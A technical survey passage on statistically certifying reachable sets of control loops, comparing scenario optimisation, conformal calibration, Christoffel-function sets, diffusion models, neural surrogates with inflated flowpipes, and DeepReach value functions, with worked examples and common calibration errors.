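The runs left off the list act as a test that the set has passed. The test is biased because the algorithm chose which runs to leave off, so the formula gives a larger ε to account for that choice. When a few runs are enough to determine the set, the list is short and ε is small.

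Paccagnan and colleagues tried the method on the Duffing oscillator with 2,000 runs, 200 of which supplied the initial set, and β = 0.01. Over 20,000 repetitions the mean bound was 3.4%, which corresponds to a list of about 36 runs. If the 1,764 runs outside the list and the initial 200 had been fresh and none had left the set, the holdout bound would have been much tighter, at 0.26%. The method still produced smaller sets than its rivals did with the same number of runs. At matched bounds, its median set had a volume of 0.362, against 0.410 for conformal prediction and 0.406 for the holdout test, even though the rivals could choose the best of nine splits, which lowered their confidence from 99% to 91%.

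The method's developers tested it here on one system with two states. Rebuilding the set at every round could be slow for a large neural surrogate. The advantage also depends on runs being scarce, since an analyst with a fast simulator can build a set by any method, including Pick-to-Learn, and then test it on fresh holdout runs.

### Common errors

One error is to choose ε after seeing the violations and then cite a theorem that requires ε to be fixed in advance. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, tested a learned safe set for three vehicles and found 731 unsafe starting states among 3,684,118. They set the conformal error rate to (731+1)/(3,684,118+1), which depends on the sample. Dietrich and colleagues point out that this invalidates the conformal argument, and O'Sullivan and colleagues raise the same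 objection to letting the sample determine the number of discards. Despite the invalid derivation, Lin and Bansal's bound holds for a set fixed before the test, because their formula is the holdout formula and the holdout theorem allows the number of violations to be random.

Dietrich and colleagues repair the conformal argument by making it hold for all N+1 possible counts at once, allowing each a confidence failure of β/(N+1). This loosens the bound. On the Duffing oscillator with β = 10^-9, the repaired bound averaged 2.80% with 1,500 runs and 0.84% with 15,000, compared with 2.26% and 0.73% for the holdout test.

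*On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals* (Coppola and Mazo, 2025) uses an example with two calibration runs to show why a conformal guarantee is not an estimate of a failure rate. Each run scores 1 if it is unsafe and 0 if it is safe, and the levels are chosen to guarantee at least 10% coverage with 81% confidence. If either calibration run is safe, the prediction for a new run is "safe". If both are unsafe, the prediction is "safe or unsafe", which is always correct. If 95% of all runs are unsafe, both calibration runs are unsafe in 90.25% of draws, so the guarantee holds, but only because the prediction usually includes both outcomes. When the prediction is "safe", it is correct for only 5% of new runs.

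Coppola and Mazo instead recommend binomial confidence intervals, such as the Clopper–Pearson interval, whose upper limit is the holdout formula. Their example does not rule out a pass mark fixed in advance. If an analyst decides beforehand to pass the system when at most one of the two runs is unsafe, a system with more than 90% unsafe runs will pass in at most 19% of two-run samples.

Testing a set on the runs used to build it is a worse mistake. Suppose an analyst draws the tightest box around 459 end states with twelve independent coordinates. The box misses about 5% of new end states on average, because each of the twelve coordinate ranges misses 2/460 of them. Applying the zero-violation rule to the original 459 would wrongly indicate 99% coverage with 99% confidence, because none of them can lie outside a box drawn around them.

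Repeating the calibration until the result passes is harder to spot, since each attempt looks correct by itself. Suppose an analyst plans 29,956 runs and requires that none escape. One does, so the analyst extends the test to about 47,400 runs, which would have been the right number if the plan had allowed one escape from the start, and sees no more escapes. A set that runs escape with probability just over 10^-4 passes this two-stage procedure 7.6% of the time, rather than the intended 5%. If an analyst keeps revising a bad set and testing each revision on new runs, with a 5% chance of a false pass each time, the chance of at least one false pass exceeds one half after 14 attempts.

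The remedy is to divide β among the attempts before starting. Allowing β/2 for the first, β/4 for the second and so on keeps the total below β no matter how many attempts follow, as long as each uses fresh runs. At ε = 10^-4 and β = 0.05, a tenth attempt would need about 99,000 runs without an escape.

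## Estimating the reachable set from samples alone

The previous section's procedures can certify a set of any shape, but the analyst still has to find a set to certify. The most direct way is to simulate the loop many times, record each run's state at a chosen step, and fit a set around these end states without modelling how the loop produced them. A set with a poorly matched shape can pass its coverage check and still be thousands of times larger than the reachable set. Unless stated otherwise, run counts below are for the toy loop's levels, which require 99% confidence that the set misses at most 1% of end states.

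Reducing the dimension first often helps. If a requirement concerns only some of the state variables, the analyst can drop the other coordinates from each end state. *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis and Support Set Estimation with Christoffel Functions* (Devonport, Yang and colleagues, 2021) does this for a planar quadrotor with six states, keeping only horizontal position and altitude. For a height ceiling on the twelve-state quadcopter, one coordinate is enough. From here on, n is the number of coordinates kept.

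### Boxes, ellipsoids and sums of bumps

Scenario optimisation starts from a family of sets described by adjustable numbers θ, with a function g(x, θ) that is at most zero inside the set. Dietrich and colleagues write the problem as

minimise Vol(θ) subject to g(x_i, θ) ≤ 0 for every sampled end state x_i,

where Vol is the volume or a stand-in for it. For a box, the answer is the smallest and largest sampled value of each coordinate. Minimising the sum of the widths gives the same box and makes the problem convex, so the scenario theorem applies with 2n adjustable numbers. With n = 12 that is 24 numbers and about 3,700 runs. An ellipsoid has 90 numbers and needs about 11,300. Alternatively, the analyst can fit either shape to fewer runs and test it on 459 fresh ones.

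Boxes and ellipsoids are convex, so they fill in any holes in the reachable set and join its separate pieces. A box also ignores correlation between coordinates. In a traffic model that Devonport and colleagues studied, the smallest box around the vehicle densities on two road segments was somewhat too large, because the reachable densities formed a slanted region inside it. The excess volume from a poorly matched shape grows quickly with dimension. The smallest box around a disc has 1.27 times its area, but in twelve dimensions the smallest box around a ball has about 3,070 times its volume. The smallest ellipsoid around a twelve-dimensional cube has about 970 times the cube's volume.

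Dietrich and colleagues also fit nonconvex sets, for example with a sum of radial basis functions, which are smooth bumps that each peak at a chosen centre. The set contains the points where the sum exceeds a threshold. Bumps in different places can produce separate pieces, and a ring of bumps can leave a hole. Because the problem is no longer convex, the bound on the missed probability has to come from a holdout test or wait-and-judge. The number of bumps can also become too large, since five positions along each coordinate give 25 centres in two dimensions and 244 million in twelve. Placing centres only near the samples avoids most of these, but the set may then miss regions between the samples.

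### Level sets of the inverse Christoffel function

Polynomials can describe curved sets without choosing centres. Let v(x) list every product of the coordinates up to total degree p. For two coordinates and p = 2, v(x) is (1, x₁, x₂, x₁², x₁x₂, x₂²). Devonport and colleagues use v(x) to estimate the reachable set from samples.

1. Average the matrix v(x_i)v(x_i)^T over the sampled end states to get M.
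2. Give each state x the score C(x) = v(x)^T M^{-1} v(x), the inverse Christoffel function.
3. Find the largest score among the samples, and keep every state that scores no more than this.

With p = 1 and one coordinate, the score is one plus the squared distance from the mean in standard deviations. With more coordinates, its level sets are ellipsoids. Higher degrees allow bends and holes. An equivalent definition explains why. The value 1/C(x) is the smallest average of q² over the samples, where q can be any polynomial of degree at most p that equals 1 at x. If x is far from the samples, some such q stays close to zero at all of them, so C(x) is large. If x is surrounded by samples, no such q can do this.

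M has C(n+p, p) rows. For n = 12 and p = 4 this is 1,820, so M has 3.3 million entries, which a laptop handles easily. At p = 10, M would take up about 3.3 terabytes. If there are fewer runs than rows, M cannot be inverted unless the analyst adds a small constant to its diagonal, as Devonport and colleagues do. With exactly 1,820 runs and no added constant, every sampled state gets the same score, so a useful fit needs considerably more runs.

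The original guarantee uses the same runs to build and certify the set, and requires

N ≥ (5/ε) · [ ln(4/β) + C(n+2p, n) · ln(40/ε) ].

The factor C(n+2p, n) bounds the VC dimension of the family of sets, which is the largest number of points the family can separate in every possible way.

| Coordinates n | Rows of M, p = 4 | Rows of M, p = 10 | Runs the bound requires, p = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | 66 | 190,000 |
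| 6 | 210 | 8,008 | 12.5 million |
| 12 | 1,820 | 646,646 | 522 million |

Devonport and colleagues also derive a bound that depends on the data, by treating the score as the variance of a Gaussian process (a random function fitted to the samples). The analyst adds runs in batches until the bound is small enough. For a set of degree 10 around the Duffing oscillator, with ε = 0.1 and β = 10^-9, this method took 11,000 runs instead of 70,307. A holdout test with the same ε and β needs only 197 new runs.

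Tebjou, Frehse and Chamroukhi (2023), in *Data-driven Reachability using Christoffel Functions and Conformal Prediction*, use this difference. They compute M from training runs and set the threshold at the largest score among N separate calibration runs. With confidence 1 − β, the set misses at most 1 − β^{1/N} of the probability mass. This is the same bound as the zero-violation rule, so 459 calibration runs are enough for a 1% miss at 99% confidence, for any n and p.

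They also dispute the original theorem, calling it a conjecture because the same samples determine both the polynomial and the threshold. I think the objection is mistaken. A VC bound holds for every set in the family at once, including one chosen by looking at the data, which is why it needs so many runs. Their own version without a split is harder to justify, because it uses all the runs for both purposes, while the proof they cite for its guarantee requires the scoring function to be independent of the calibration runs.

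Tebjou and colleagues tested their split method on a reachable set made of four separate squares, using 8,000 training runs and 2,000 calibration runs. The computed Christoffel set wrongly included 49.5% of the unreachable points in the surrounding area at degree 6 and 7.2% at degree 18. The local outlier factor, a standard outlier detector, wrongly included only 3.4%, though the Christoffel sets performed better when the training runs contained bad data. Degree 18 requires a matrix with 190 rows in two dimensions, but 86 million in twelve.

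Outliers in the calibration data, such as sensor errors, affect the guarantee. If at most b of the N calibration states are outliers, Tebjou and colleagues set the threshold at the (b+1)-th largest score. With 2,000 calibration runs and up to 5% outliers, their formula gives about 90% confidence that the set misses at most 6% of states, but less than 1% confidence that it misses at most 4%.

### Convex hulls, padding and adversarial sampling

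The convex hull of the end states needs no choice of degree or bumps, but without padding it works badly in high dimensions. If a million end states are drawn uniformly from a twelve-dimensional ball, their hull misses more than half of the probability. The expected miss is the chance that one more state, drawn the same way, falls outside the hull. Each state is equally likely to have been drawn last, so this chance equals the expected share of all the states that are corners of their combined hull, and in twelve dimensions most of them are.

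Thomas Lew, Marco Pavone and co-authors bound the distance between the sampled hull and the hull of the true reachable set. Padding the sampled hull by this bound gives a set that contains every reachable state, at a stated confidence. According to Liu and colleagues, this result needs Lipschitz dynamics and a minimum sampling density, as their own covering bound does. They say it also needs the starting set to satisfy r-convexity, a regularity condition weaker than their thickness condition.

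If any of these conditions fails, samples may almost never come near some reachable states. Liu and colleagues show two such difficulties using the system dx/dt = x², dy/dt = 0, which has no global Lipschitz constant. The distance error grew faster than exponentially with the horizon, and for a star-shaped starting set it largely stopped shrinking as they added runs. In practice the analyst also needs a proven value for the Lipschitz constant, because comparing sampled runs gives only a lower bound on it.

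The covering bound given earlier for recovering the set itself can be solved for the padding. For a starting ball of radius 1, uniform sampling, LT = 1 and 99% confidence, it gives a padding of 0.39 with 10,000 runs in two dimensions and 0.045 with a million. In twelve dimensions, a million runs still leave a padding of 4.5. This is looser than the bound from a single run from the centre, since the same Lipschitz bound guarantees that every other run ends within 2.72 of it.

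An analyst who needs only a coverage claim can use distance from the hull as a conformal score and set the padding from 459 calibration runs. This requires none of the three assumptions, but the padded hull is no longer guaranteed to contain every reachable state. In both versions, the hull fills in any holes in the reachable set and joins its separate pieces.

Lew and Pavone also devised adversarial sampling, the adaptive scheme that Liu and colleagues tried on robot arms. It gives a larger hull for the same number of simulations, but because its runs are not independent, they cannot support a coverage claim on their own. The analyst can still build the hull from these runs and calibrate it on fresh random ones.

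### Learning the state distribution with a diffusion model

In *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis via Diffusion Models with PAC Guarantees*, Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026) replace the polynomial with a diffusion model, the type of neural network behind many image generators. They add random noise to sampled states and train the network to predict that noise from the noisy state and the time step. To score a new state, they add noise to it and measure the network's squared prediction error, which tends to be small for states like those in the training data. They repeat this eight times at each of the three lowest of 1,000 noise levels, so one score takes 24 network evaluations.

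In theory, an ideal network's average score approximately ranks states by probability density. Keeping the densest states gives the smallest set for a given coverage, so a good network should produce a tight set. However, that set leaves out the states where runs rarely end, even if those states are dangerous.

For calibration, Huang and colleagues try a grid of thresholds at each of K time steps. They choose the smallest threshold for which a statistical test, at level β/K, rejects the hypothesis that the miss rate exceeds ε. With confidence 1−β, the set at every step then has a miss rate of at most ε. This guarantee applies to each step separately, so it is weaker than coverage of whole runs. They set ε to 0.1% but β to 0.2, so the confidence is only 80%. They report overlap as the volume shared by the computed and reference sets, divided by their combined volume.

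| Test system | State variables | Runs | Measured miss rate | Overlap, diffusion | Overlap, Christoffel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duffing oscillator | 2 | 1,000,000 | 0.08% | 0.887 | 0.381 |
| Planar quadrotor (overlap in 2 coordinates) | 6 | 1,000,000 | 0.091% | 0.827 | 0.583 |
| Gray–Scott chemical reaction | 8,192 | 10,000 | 0.008% | not measured | not tested |

None of these systems has a neural controller. The comparison also favors the diffusion model, because Huang and colleagues calibrated its threshold to leave out up to 0.1% of states, while the Christoffel set had no such calibration and missed none. Tebjou and colleagues' version of the Christoffel set would have made the comparison fairer. Even so, the threshold is unlikely to explain the whole difference on the Duffing oscillator, whose reachable set develops thin filaments and gaps. There the Christoffel sets worsened above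 degree 14 because the polynomials began to oscillate. The diffusion model needs plenty of data to do well, and its overlap was 0.605 with 10,000 runs but only 0.329 with 1,000.

The chemical test has the most impressive dimension but the weakest guarantee. It used 2,000 of its 10,000 runs for calibration. Even if none of them fell outside the set, a set that misses 0.1% of runs would produce that result with probability 0.999^2000, or 13.5%. The joint claim over 50 steps requires that probability to be at most 0.4% at each step, which takes about 5,520 calibration runs. The low measured miss rate is still useful evidence, but it does not establish the stated guarantee. It is also unclear how tight the set is. The set excluded both striped patterns from a reaction with different settings and states with added noise equal to 2% of each pixel's standard deviation. A smooth, unreachable pattern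 closer to the training data would be a harder test.

Huang and colleagues also bound the average volume of the reachable states that the estimated set misses. The bound requires a minimum density for starting states and a limit on how much the dynamics expand volume. For the Duffing oscillator at 30 time units, the bound is 0.055% of the area of the starting set. Like a bound on missed probability, this bound does not limit how far outside the estimated set a reachable state may be.

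The diffusion set is also awkward to use in a safety check. A short calculation shows whether a box or ellipsoid touches a flat boundary such as a height ceiling. A diffusion model can only score one state at a time, so finding no unsafe state inside the set does not prove there is none. Each score also uses fresh random noise, so a borderline state may count as inside the set on one evaluation and outside on the next.

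### Choosing a method

The table assumes that the analyst has already dropped the coordinates the requirement does not mention. The run counts include fitting and calibration.

| Coordinates kept | Shape of the end states | Affordable runs | Reasonable first choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to a few dozen | one roughly convex cloud | a few thousand | ellipsoid, or a box if the coordinates are nearly independent |
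| 2 or 3 | curved, with holes or in pieces | a few thousand | Christoffel set of degree 10 to 15 |
| 4 to 12 | curved, with holes or in pieces | tens of thousands | Christoffel set of degree 4 or lower |
| More than 12 | curved, with holes or in pieces | 100,000 or more | diffusion model |
| 2 or 3, with a distance guarantee | roughly convex | 10,000 or more | padded hull, if its assumptions hold |

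The ranges are rough, and the row for 4 to 12 coordinates is extrapolated from matrix sizes because Devonport, Tebjou and their colleagues fitted Christoffel sets in only two dimensions. With 100 calibration runs, the lowest miss rate the analyst can claim at 99% confidence is 4.5%, whatever the shape of the set. If the shape of the end states is unknown, the analyst can fit several kinds of set to the training runs, choose one by its size and its fit to those runs, and only then calibrate it on the held-out runs.

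## Learning a model of the loop and inflating its reachable set

The methods in the previous section fit a set to the end states of runs without using their starting states. In the toy loop, the starting state determines the state after one step to within 0.1 either way, although the reachable states at that step cover an interval 1.2 wide. A surrogate is a learned model that predicts a run from its starting state. If the surrogate is simple enough for a sound reachability tool to analyze, the analyst can compute a set that contains all its predictions, then enlarge the set to allow for prediction errors.

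### From sampled runs to an inflated flowpipe

Hashemi and colleagues introduced this procedure in 2023 and applied it to the quadcopter in five steps.

1. Simulate training runs, and fit a neural network that predicts the twelve state variables one step ahead. Their network has three hidden layers of 20 ReLU neurons. Applying it 50 times in a row gives a function F that turns a starting state into a predicted run of 600 numbers.
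2. Compute a set X̄ that contains F(x(0)) for every x(0) in the starting box.
3. Simulate 40,000 fresh runs, and record how far each of the 600 numbers in each run lies from its prediction.
4. For each of the 600 numbers, take a high-ranked error as a bound, using the conformal rank rule. The bounds define a box E centred on zero.
5. Return the Minkowski sum X̄ ⊕ E, which consists of every sum of a point in X̄ and a point in E.

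The proof of coverage takes a few lines. Let σ be a new run that starts at x(0). The reachability tool proves that

F(x(0)) ∈ X̄ for every x(0) in the starting set,

and the calibration runs support the claim that

P( σ − F(x(0)) ∈ E ) ≥ 1 − ε.

The run σ is the sum of the prediction F(x(0)) and the error σ − F(x(0)), so it lies in X̄ ⊕ E whenever the error lies in E, which happens with probability at least 1 − ε. Step 2 is sound, but steps 3 and 4 are statistical, so the final claim is also statistical and subject to all the conditions that earlier sections attached to such claims.

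The sound step applies only to the surrogate, which has no noise. Gaussian noise rules out a useful sound flowpipe for the quadcopter itself, but here the errors include the effect of that noise. Poor training makes E larger, but the guarantee still holds because the proof does not assume that the surrogate is accurate.

The failure probabilities of the 600 bounds add up, so 40,000 calibration runs support at most 98.5% coverage of the whole run, even if the bound for each number is its largest error. This is slightly less than the 99% that Hashemi and colleagues state.

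### Slack in the Minkowski sum

The sum includes cases where the most extreme prediction and the most extreme error occur together, which rarely happens in a real run. Suppose the surrogate for the toy loop has learned x(1) = 0.5x(0) exactly. Its predictions fill ±0.5, and its error is the disturbance, which stays within ±0.099 in 99% of draws, so the inflated set is ±0.599. A run leaves this set only if it starts very close to 1 or −1 and the disturbance is very close to its limit in the same direction. About five runs in a million do so, far fewer than the one in a hundred permitted under the claim.

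The same effect appears in the 2024 experiments by Hashemi and colleagues. On a two-state system with a 95% target, the error bound held for 95.05% of test runs, but the flowpipe contained 96.31% of them. On the quadcopter with a 99.99% target, all 10,000 test runs stayed inside the flowpipe.

An analyst who wants a smaller set can calibrate the flowpipe directly by scoring each run with the smallest factor λ for which X̄ ⊕ λE contains it. In the toy loop, this shrinks the ideal 99% set after one step to ±0.555. But the smaller set gives less protection to the worst starts. A run from x = 1 leaves it with probability 22.5%, compared with 0.5% for the inflated set, ±0.599. The inflated set meets the 1% limit for every start in this loop only because the surrogate's error doesn't depend on the start. If it did, the calibration would bound only the exit probability averaged over starts.

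### Exact and approximate star sets

Hashemi and colleagues compute X̄ with star sets. Each point in a star set is a centre plus a weighted sum of basis vectors, where the weights satisfy linear constraints. A linear layer maps one star set exactly to another, so only the ReLU neurons cause difficulty.

If a neuron's input can have either sign, the exact method splits the star in two and tracks both parts. The approximate method keeps one star and lets the neuron's output vary within a triangle around the true function. If the input ranges from −1 to 1, for example, the triangle allows any output from 0 to 0.5 at input 0, where the true output is 0. This slack accumulates over many neurons, but the exact method can produce too many stars to handle.

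Partitioning the starting set helps both methods, because fewer neurons can take either sign over a small piece. If the example's inputs are divided at 0, the neuron is linear on each half and the slack disappears. For the 2024 quadcopter experiment, Hashemi and colleagues used the approximate method on 64 pieces, the number that results from halving each of the six coordinates that vary at the start. Partitioning tightens only X̄, and the same error box still inflates every piece.

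### One step, the whole run or a segment

A one-step surrogate is small and easy to train, but its errors feed into its later predictions. If each step adds an error of at most η, and the surrogate can stretch the difference between two states by a factor L, the total after K steps can reach

η(1 + L + L² + … + L^{K−1}).

This never exceeds 2η when L = 0.5, but it is about 209η when L = 1.05 and K = 50. One-step surrogates therefore suit loops whose runs converge quickly and can do badly on loops that amplify small differences.

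The 2024 surrogate predicts the whole run at once from the starting state, so no prediction depends on an earlier one. For the quadcopter, it computes 1,200 numbers from 12. Hashemi and colleagues made the task easier by training on every second time step and interpolating the others in the network's last layer. They also penalised networks whose output changes too much when the starting state changes slightly, because these give loose reachable sets. The network was still too large for the exact method.

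PCA-DDReach, a 2025 method by Hashemi and colleagues, divides the horizon into segments and trains a separate small network for each. Every network predicts its segment directly from the starting state, so errors do not pass from one segment to the next. For the quadcopter, they used 100 networks, one per time step, each with a single hidden layer of 24 neurons. A layer of that size can divide the six-dimensional starting box into at most 190,051 pieces, and usually far fewer. A first layer of 200 neurons, a size they considered in 2024, could divide it into about 85 billion. The small networks made exact analysis of the quadcopter practical, but they had to return to the approximate method for the car powertrain because its starting set was larger.

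Because separate networks predict the segments, the combined flowpipe can pair a prediction for step 10 from one starting state with a prediction for step 11 from another. This doesn't affect a check that the height stays below a ceiling at each step, but it would weaken a check on how much the height changes between steps.

### Training for the largest errors

Neural networks usually learn by minimising the average squared error, but the inflation depends on the rare large errors. Suppose surrogate A always misses by 0.1, while surrogate B misses by 0.02 on 99% of runs and by 0.5 on the rest. B has less than a third of A's average squared error. But at 99.5% coverage, B needs an inflation of 0.5 and A needs only 0.1.

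The 2024 method instead trains the surrogate to reduce a chosen quantile of its scores. Let R_i be the score of training run i, defined as its largest error after multiplying the error in each number j by a scaling factor α_j. Training adjusts the network, the factors α_j and a number q together to minimise

c Σ_i [ δ·max(R_i − q, 0) + (1−δ)·max(q − R_i, 0) ] + q Σ_j 1/α_j,

where δ is the target coverage and c is a large constant. If the network is held fixed, raising q slightly adds 1−δ to the bracket for every run with a score below q, and subtracts δ for every run above it. The two effects balance when a fraction δ of the scores lie below q, so this part makes q the required quantile. The last term is the sum of the half-widths of the error box. If q alone took its place, training could reach a meaningless minimum by setting every α_j to zero.

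On the two-state system, quantile training gave a visibly tighter flowpipe than squared-error training. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss, because the quantile version learned its scaling factors during training, while the squared-error version took them from the largest training errors. The method also has little data to learn from at very high coverage. With 40,000 training runs and a 99.99% target, only about four runs have scores above the quantile.

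### Turning and moving the error box

The 2024 error box is centred on zero and aligned with the state variables, so it is larger than necessary if the surrogate is consistently too high or if its errors in two variables tend to occur together. PCA-DDReach corrects both problems with principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which data vary most. The method subtracts the mean training error, rotates the coordinates to match those directions, and calibrates a box in the new coordinates on fresh runs.

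Suppose the errors in two variables fill an ellipse tilted at 45 degrees, with half-lengths of 1 and 0.1. The smallest box aligned with the variables' axes has an area of 2.02, while a box tilted to match the ellipse has an area of 0.4, about a fifth as much. But the tilted box extends to 0.78 in each variable, and the untilted box only to 0.71. Aligning the box with the principal components therefore reduces its volume but can loosen the bound on a single variable. When the limit applies to one variable, such as a height ceiling, the analyst should compare both boxes.

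Hashemi and colleagues compared PCA-DDReach with the 2024 method on the quadcopter at 99.99% coverage. PCA-DDReach gave tighter bounds in their plots, but it also used different networks and a different star-set method, so the comparison does not show how much rotating the error box contributed. Each segment lasted one time step, so the rotated box used correlations between state variables within a step but not across steps.

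Capturing correlations over the whole run would mean working with error vectors of 1,200 numbers. An analyst could use a singular value decomposition to find the few strongest directions and describe the errors by those. The error set would also need a calibrated bound on the error in the remaining directions. Without one, the set has zero width in those directions, and almost every run falls outside it.

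### Linear surrogates

A linear surrogate avoids most of the difficulty with ReLU neurons. Some nonlinear systems become linear with extra state variables. If x₁ halves at each step and x₂ changes by an amount proportional to x₁², the system is linear in x₁, x₂ and a third variable y = x₁², because y shrinks to a quarter of its value at each step. The Koopman operator generalises this idea, though most systems would need infinitely many extra variables to become exactly linear.

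*Scalable Data-Driven Reachability Analysis and Control via Koopman Operators* (Nath, Yin and Chou, 2026) approximates the Koopman operator with a finite matrix. An encoder network turns the quadcopter's twelve state variables into 24, the matrix advances these through time, and a decoder network turns them back into the original twelve. To bound the state at any step, a sound tool has to handle only the encoder and decoder, instead of a nonlinear plant and controller at every step. The remaining steps follow the same procedure as before, with one score per run.

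On a quadcopter with 200 time steps, Nath and colleagues report an average log-volume of −40.66, against −23.35 for the 2024 method. If the logarithms are natural, the 2024 set has 33 million times the volume, which is a factor of only about 4.2 in each of the twelve coordinates. A purely sound method reached −30.32 on the same quadcopter model, a smaller volume than the 2024 method's, so sampling does not guarantee a tighter set. Nath and colleagues ran the rival methods themselves, and more tuning of those methods might have narrowed the gap.

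The controller also differs from a typical neural controller, because Nath and colleagues design it within the linear model to follow a reference path. An existing neural controller would reintroduce nonlinearity at every step, unless the analyst fitted the linear model to the whole closed loop.

The guarantee relies on only 100 calibration runs and holds on average over possible calibration samples. At a 99% target, there is a 37% chance that the error bound itself covers less than 99% of runs. The inflated set still contained every quadcopter test run, probably because the Minkowski sum adds slack.

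*Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* uses a simpler surrogate, a linear model of the plant fitted by least squares. It represents the starting set and a set of allowed inputs as zonotopes, which are shapes built by adding line segments, and propagates them through the model. It then scales the errors by their standard deviations at each step and adds a calibrated box. Local linear models extend the method to nonlinear plants.

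This surrogate models only the plant, so the calibration predictions use the inputs that the controller actually applied. The prediction errors then depend on the controller only through flaws in the model, and the same sets can apply to a new controller that stays within the allowed inputs. The flowpipe is looser because it has to contain the states reached under every allowed input sequence. In the toy loop, with inputs between −1 and 1, the predicted sets after one, two and three steps would be ±1.5, ±2 and ±2.5 even before inflation, while the true sets are ±0.6, ±0.4 and ±0.3.

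### Recognising a poor surrogate

A poor surrogate can pass a coverage test. If a surrogate for the toy loop learned x(1) = −0.5x(0), with the wrong sign, its predictions would still fill ±0.5, but its errors would reach 1.1. The inflated set could then extend to ±1.6, while the true set is ±0.6. A surrogate that always predicted zero would give a much tighter set, because its error box would be a box around the runs. A surrogate is therefore useful only if its inflated flowpipe is tighter than a calibrated box around the same runs.

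Nath and colleagues compared surrogates on a simulated one-legged hopping robot. A linear model with polynomial variables had a root-mean-square height error of about 2,700 within five steps, while their neural version's error was about 0.01. The neural version still gave wide velocity bounds, because the hopper's velocity jumps when its foot hits the ground.

The analyst can detect heavy-tailed errors in the calibration data before building the set. For a single Gaussian error with mean zero, the 99.99% bound is about 5.8 times the median absolute error. A much larger ratio means that a few runs determine the inflation for every run. The analyst can then add training data where those few runs start.

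A surrogate's errors are sometimes large in one region and small elsewhere. If it misses by 0.02 on 98% of starts and by 0.5 on the remaining 2%, a 99% error bound has to be 0.5 for every start. Nath and colleagues measured a similar loss of tightness when they used one inflation for all reference paths instead of calibrating for each path. The table converts their average log-volumes into the average factor by which each coordinate of the set widens, again assuming natural logarithms.

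| System | State variables | Widening per coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Unicycle | 3 | 2.6 times |
| Planar quadcopter | 6 | 14.8 times |
| Quadcopter | 12 | 1.9 times |
| Hopping robot | 11 | 1.3 times |
| Swimming robot | 28 | 1.4 times |

The alternative is to divide the starting set into regions and calibrate each one separately, which gives every region its own inflation and coverage guarantee but requires many more simulations. At 99% coverage and 99% joint confidence, 64 regions need 873 simulation runs each for calibration, or about 56,000 in total, compared with 459 for a single inflation.

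## Learning which states are safe and correcting the answer by sampling

The methods so far follow runs forward from a given starting set. Another approach works backwards from the unsafe states to find the starting states from which the loop can still avoid them. The result is a function over states that is positive where the loop can stay safe and zero or negative elsewhere. Checking a new starting state then takes one evaluation, and the function also supplies a controller. With more than about five state variables, researchers usually have to learn this function with a neural network, and they use sampling to find out how far to trust it.

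### The value function as a game

Let l(x) be the distance from state x to the unsafe set, negative inside it. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability treats the rest of the run as a game in which the controller maximizes the smallest l along the run and the disturbance minimizes it. The value V(x, t) is the smallest l when both play optimally from x at time t until the end of the horizon, T. The states with V ≤ 0 form the backward reachable tube, from which a worst-case disturbance can force a failure.

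A variant of the toy loop illustrates this. The plant is still x(k+1) = x(k) + 0.5u(k) + w(k), but now the controller can choose any u between −1 and 1, the disturbance can reach ±0.6, and states at or beyond ±1 are unsafe. At each step, the controller can push the state inward by 0.5 and the disturbance can push it outward by 0.6, so a state beyond ±0.5 can move outward by a net 0.1 per step despite the controller's full effort. With three steps left, the value at such a state is 0.7 − |x|, and the safe starting states are those strictly between −0.7 and 0.7.

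In continuous time, V solves the equation

min{ ∂V/∂t + H(x, ∇V), l(x) − V } = 0, with V(x, T) = l(x),

where H(x, ∇V) = max over u of min over d of ∇V · f(x, u, d), and d is the disturbance. The first term says that V stays constant along a run when both sides play optimally. The second keeps V from exceeding l, so a run that enters the unsafe set and leaves again still counts as a failure. The control that attains the maximum in H is the safety policy. For a loop with a fixed neural controller, the maximum over u drops out.

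The standard solvers store V on a grid. With 101 grid points per state variable, three variables need about a million values. Six need 10^12 values, or about 4 terabytes, and nine need about 4 million terabytes. *DeepReach* (Bansal and Tomlin, 2020) puts the practical limit at five variables.

### Training on the equation

DeepReach replaces the grid with a network that takes x and t and returns a value. It trains without solved examples. At each training step it draws about 65,000 random states, computes the left-hand side of the equation from the network's own derivatives, and adjusts the weights to bring this residual closer to zero. Training starts at time T, where the value is known to be l(x), and gradually moves to earlier times. The network uses sine functions instead of ReLUs because the slope of a ReLU network is piecewise constant and fits ∇V poorly.

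Training took 16 hours for a pursuit game between two aircraft, which has three state variables, and 20 hours for a nine-variable game in which one pursuer tries to force a collision with or between two evaders. On the three-variable problem, the learned tube differed from the true one by 0.43% of volume. Bansal and Tomlin acknowledge that prediction errors are inevitable and make theoretical guarantees difficult.

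The average residual can be low even when there are large errors in a few places, and those errors can cause an unsafe state to be classified as safe. Jang and Xiao (2026), in *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows*, prove that for problems without a disturbance, even a function with zero residual almost everywhere can differ from V, because V has kinks where the residual is undefined. They also prove that any such function lies on or above V, which is the unsafe side. Trained networks never reach zero residual, and in practice they err in both directions.

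### Shifting the threshold

Lin and Bansal (2022), in *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability*, correct the learned function by testing it against its own policy. If the network calls a state safe, the policy derived from the network should keep a run from that state safe. Their procedure raises the threshold for "safe" from zero to some δ:

1. Start with δ so low that every state counts as safe.
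2. Draw N states uniformly from those with a learned value above δ.
3. Simulate a run from each state under the learned policy.
4. If any run fails, set δ to the highest learned value among the failing starts, and return to step 2 with fresh states.
5. Stop when all N runs are safe, and certify the states with values above δ.

With confidence 1−β, at most a fraction ε of the certified set is then unsafe. A run that stays safe under the learned policy proves that some control keeps that start safe, so an imperfect policy can only make the test stricter. Lin and Bansal used ε = 10^-3 and β = 10^-16, for which their formula gives N = 75,683. Repeated attempts normally weaken the confidence, but zero violations in about 36,800 runs would be enough for a single attempt. With 75,683 runs, a set with an unsafe fraction above ε passes any one round with probability around 10^-33.

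For a three-variable car problem with a well-trained model, δ was slightly negative, so the correction slightly enlarged the safe set. For three cars avoiding each other, with nine state variables, the correction removed 26% of the learned safe set. About five of a million further starts from the corrected set failed. A six-variable rocket-landing problem, where safety means reaching the landing zone, had the same failure rate after correction.

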